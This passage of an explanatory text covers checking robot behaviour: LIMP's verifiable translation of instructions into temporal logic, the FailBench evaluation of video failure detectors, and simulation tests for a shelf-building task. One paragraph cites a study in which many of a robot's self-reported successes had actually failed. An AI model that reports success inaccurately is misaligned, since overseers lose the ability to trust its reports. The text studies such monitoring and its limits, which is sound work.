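A robot can also use what it has learned from other people to interpret a new person's actions. *Need help building IKEA furniture?* (Dawson, 2021) describes a University of Southern California study in which researchers analysed video of 20 people assembling a bookcase. Their preferences fell into four main groups. For example, some might attach every shelf to one side of the frame first, while others attach each shelf at both ends before starting the next. After a new person had taken a few actions, the system assigned them to a group and predicted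 their next step, and a robot arm brought the part they would need.

The researchers entered each of the person's actions by hand, so the study didn't test whether the robot could recognise them. The sample of twenty people was also small. If one person in twenty works in a fifth way, there is a $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ chance that nobody in the sample does. The groups describe the order of assembly, so they would help a robot bring the right board at the right time but wouldn't help it understand what a bookcase is for.

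### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Some mistakes can't be corrected after they happen. The robot can put a bowl back on the table, but a mug dropped from one metre hits the floor in about 0.45 seconds, before anyone can finish a sentence. A correction also comes too late once the robot has drilled into a water pipe. To prevent this damage, somebody or something has to check the robot's interpretation before it acts.

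LIMP makes that interpretation available for checking. Quartey and three colleagues introduced it in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024). A language model translates the instruction into *temporal logic*, a notation for what has to happen, in what order, and what must not happen in the meantime. The request "bring the toy to the whiteboard and keep away from the other robot" might become

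$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(\text{pick(toy)} \land \mathbf{F}(\text{near(whiteboard)} \land \text{release(toy)})\bigr) \;\land\; \bigl(\lnot\,\text{near(robot)}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{release(toy)}\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". The robot must pick up the toy, later release it near the whiteboard, and not go near the other robot until it has done so.

Vision models then find the objects in images the robot took earlier, and a program compares positions to select the right toy if there are several. Another program converts the formula into a diagram of the stages the task can pass through. The planner finds a way through these stages and treats any area the robot must avoid as an obstacle.

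The user can check LIMP's interpretation of the instruction before the robot moves. LIMP lists the objects it found in the instruction and describes the stages in English, and the language model tries again if the user corrects it. The user can also see the chosen objects on a 3D map, but can't correct LIMP when the vision models mistake one object for another, which is the main source of error in choosing objects.

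LIMP's plans, like any others, can satisfy a wrong specification, as Quartey acknowledges. If the system mistook a cushion for the toy, a plan to deliver the cushion would pass the check. The check also can't guarantee that the gripper will hold on to the object.

A verified plan could even produce the five boards on the floor. LIMP has only three predicates, for being near something, picking it up and releasing it. "Put the five shelves in the alcove" could therefore become, for each board,

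$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(\text{near(alcove)} \land \text{release(board}_i)\bigr),$$

and a robot that puts every board on the alcove floor satisfies this. Inspection might not help much either. A description such as "release board 1 near the alcove" sounds fine to someone who takes it for granted that shelves go on the wall.

Quartey compared LIMP's plans for 150 instructions with those of two other systems. NLMap-SayCan has a language model choose a sequence of skills, and Code as Policies has it write a program. All three used the same 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody corrected LIMP's translations.

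| Share of plans that met every requirement | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phrasing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed object descriptions | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex language | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order of steps | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order of steps and spatial descriptions | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP did much better when the instruction contained explicit rules about order or places to avoid. It did worse than NLMap-SayCan on complex language, such as a request from someone who likes fruit to put something they would enjoy on the yellow sofa. Quartey explains that LIMP's translation wasn't designed to infer such implicit details. So the formal method worked best when people stated their requirements, but the trouble with the shelves comes from an unstated one.

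### Judging the result on video

After the robot finishes, a VLM can watch a recording and judge whether the attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector correctly identifies, so a detector that always answers "success" scores 50%.

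| Balanced accuracy | All scored sources | Staged mistakes (RoboFAC) | Assembly that depends on contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 90% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 85% | 54% |
| Guardian, built to detect failures | 63% | 70% | 53% |
| RoboReward-8B, built to score attempts | 62% | 82% | 50% |

The detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, but little better than guessing when it depended on whether two parts were properly connected. The evidence for a connection may occupy only a few dozen pixels. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by about two points, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong.

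A detector's score on familiar data can be misleading. In the analysis published with *Guardian* (2025), the detector recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 84% in that analysis, compared with 63% across FailBench. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% for a newer detector on attempts by a type of robot included in its training. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the newer detector ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time. The model it was built from did so 90% of the time, so the additional training on 52,598 records didn't improve the ranking on those recordings.

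Even an imperfect detector can be useful, because a robot's own reports may be worse. In two simulated tasks, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined attempts already flagged as successes and found that 47.6% and 31.8% of them had failed. If Guardian's published rates held on the first task, it would accept 91% of the real successes and 24% of the false ones. The share of failures among the attempts it accepted would be

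$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.24}{0.476 \times 0.24 + 0.524 \times 0.91} \approx 19\%.$$

FailBench tests only whether detectors can tell a successful attempt from a failure of execution, in which an action doesn't have its intended result. It doesn't test whether a detector would flag a robot for carefully laying five boards on the floor as planned. Guardian can also check plans. It detected 85% of the bad ones, but only 63% of those that involved the wrong object.

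All these detectors work mainly from images, so they may reward a result that only looks right, as people did with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp. For example, a shelf whose screws have missed their wall plugs can look like one that will hold.

### Putting books on the shelves

A more direct test is to fill the shelves. A simulator could place books wherever they stay put and a person standing in the room could reach them, then compare the total length with what the room could hold before the robot started. The upright unit holds five 80 cm rows, or 4 metres of books, but covers floor that could have held an 84 cm row, so it adds about 3.2 metres.

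Boards lying on the floor add no storage, because the bare floor would have held the same books. The same is true of a stack of boards or a unit lying on its back. A unit with its open side against the wall takes up floor space and offers no usable shelf. The test rejects all of these without any rule about orientation, so it can replace several clauses in the specification. Running the test in simulation can also catch a bad plan before the robot drills any holes.

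The test would still accept a unit that blocks the door, unless the simulated person also had to leave the room. It also assumes the shelves are for storage, so if the person wanted to paint the boards, it would reject the flat layout they needed.

Putting 20 kg of books on every shelf would check whether the unit can bear the load, but it would be a poor test of whether the unit tips over. With the weight centred over a base 30 cm deep, a forward pull at a height of 1 metre tips a free-standing unit when it exceeds

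$$F = \frac{Mg \times 0.15}{1.0}.$$

The empty unit weighs about 32 kg, so it tips under a force of about 47 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. With 100 kg of books, tipping it takes about 194 newtons. A unit that passes with every shelf full could therefore fall on a child who pulls at it while it is empty.

Screwing the unit to the wall would prevent this, but the simulator can test the screws only if someone has given it realistic information about the wall. If it treats every wall as solid, a unit screwed into crumbling plaster will pass.
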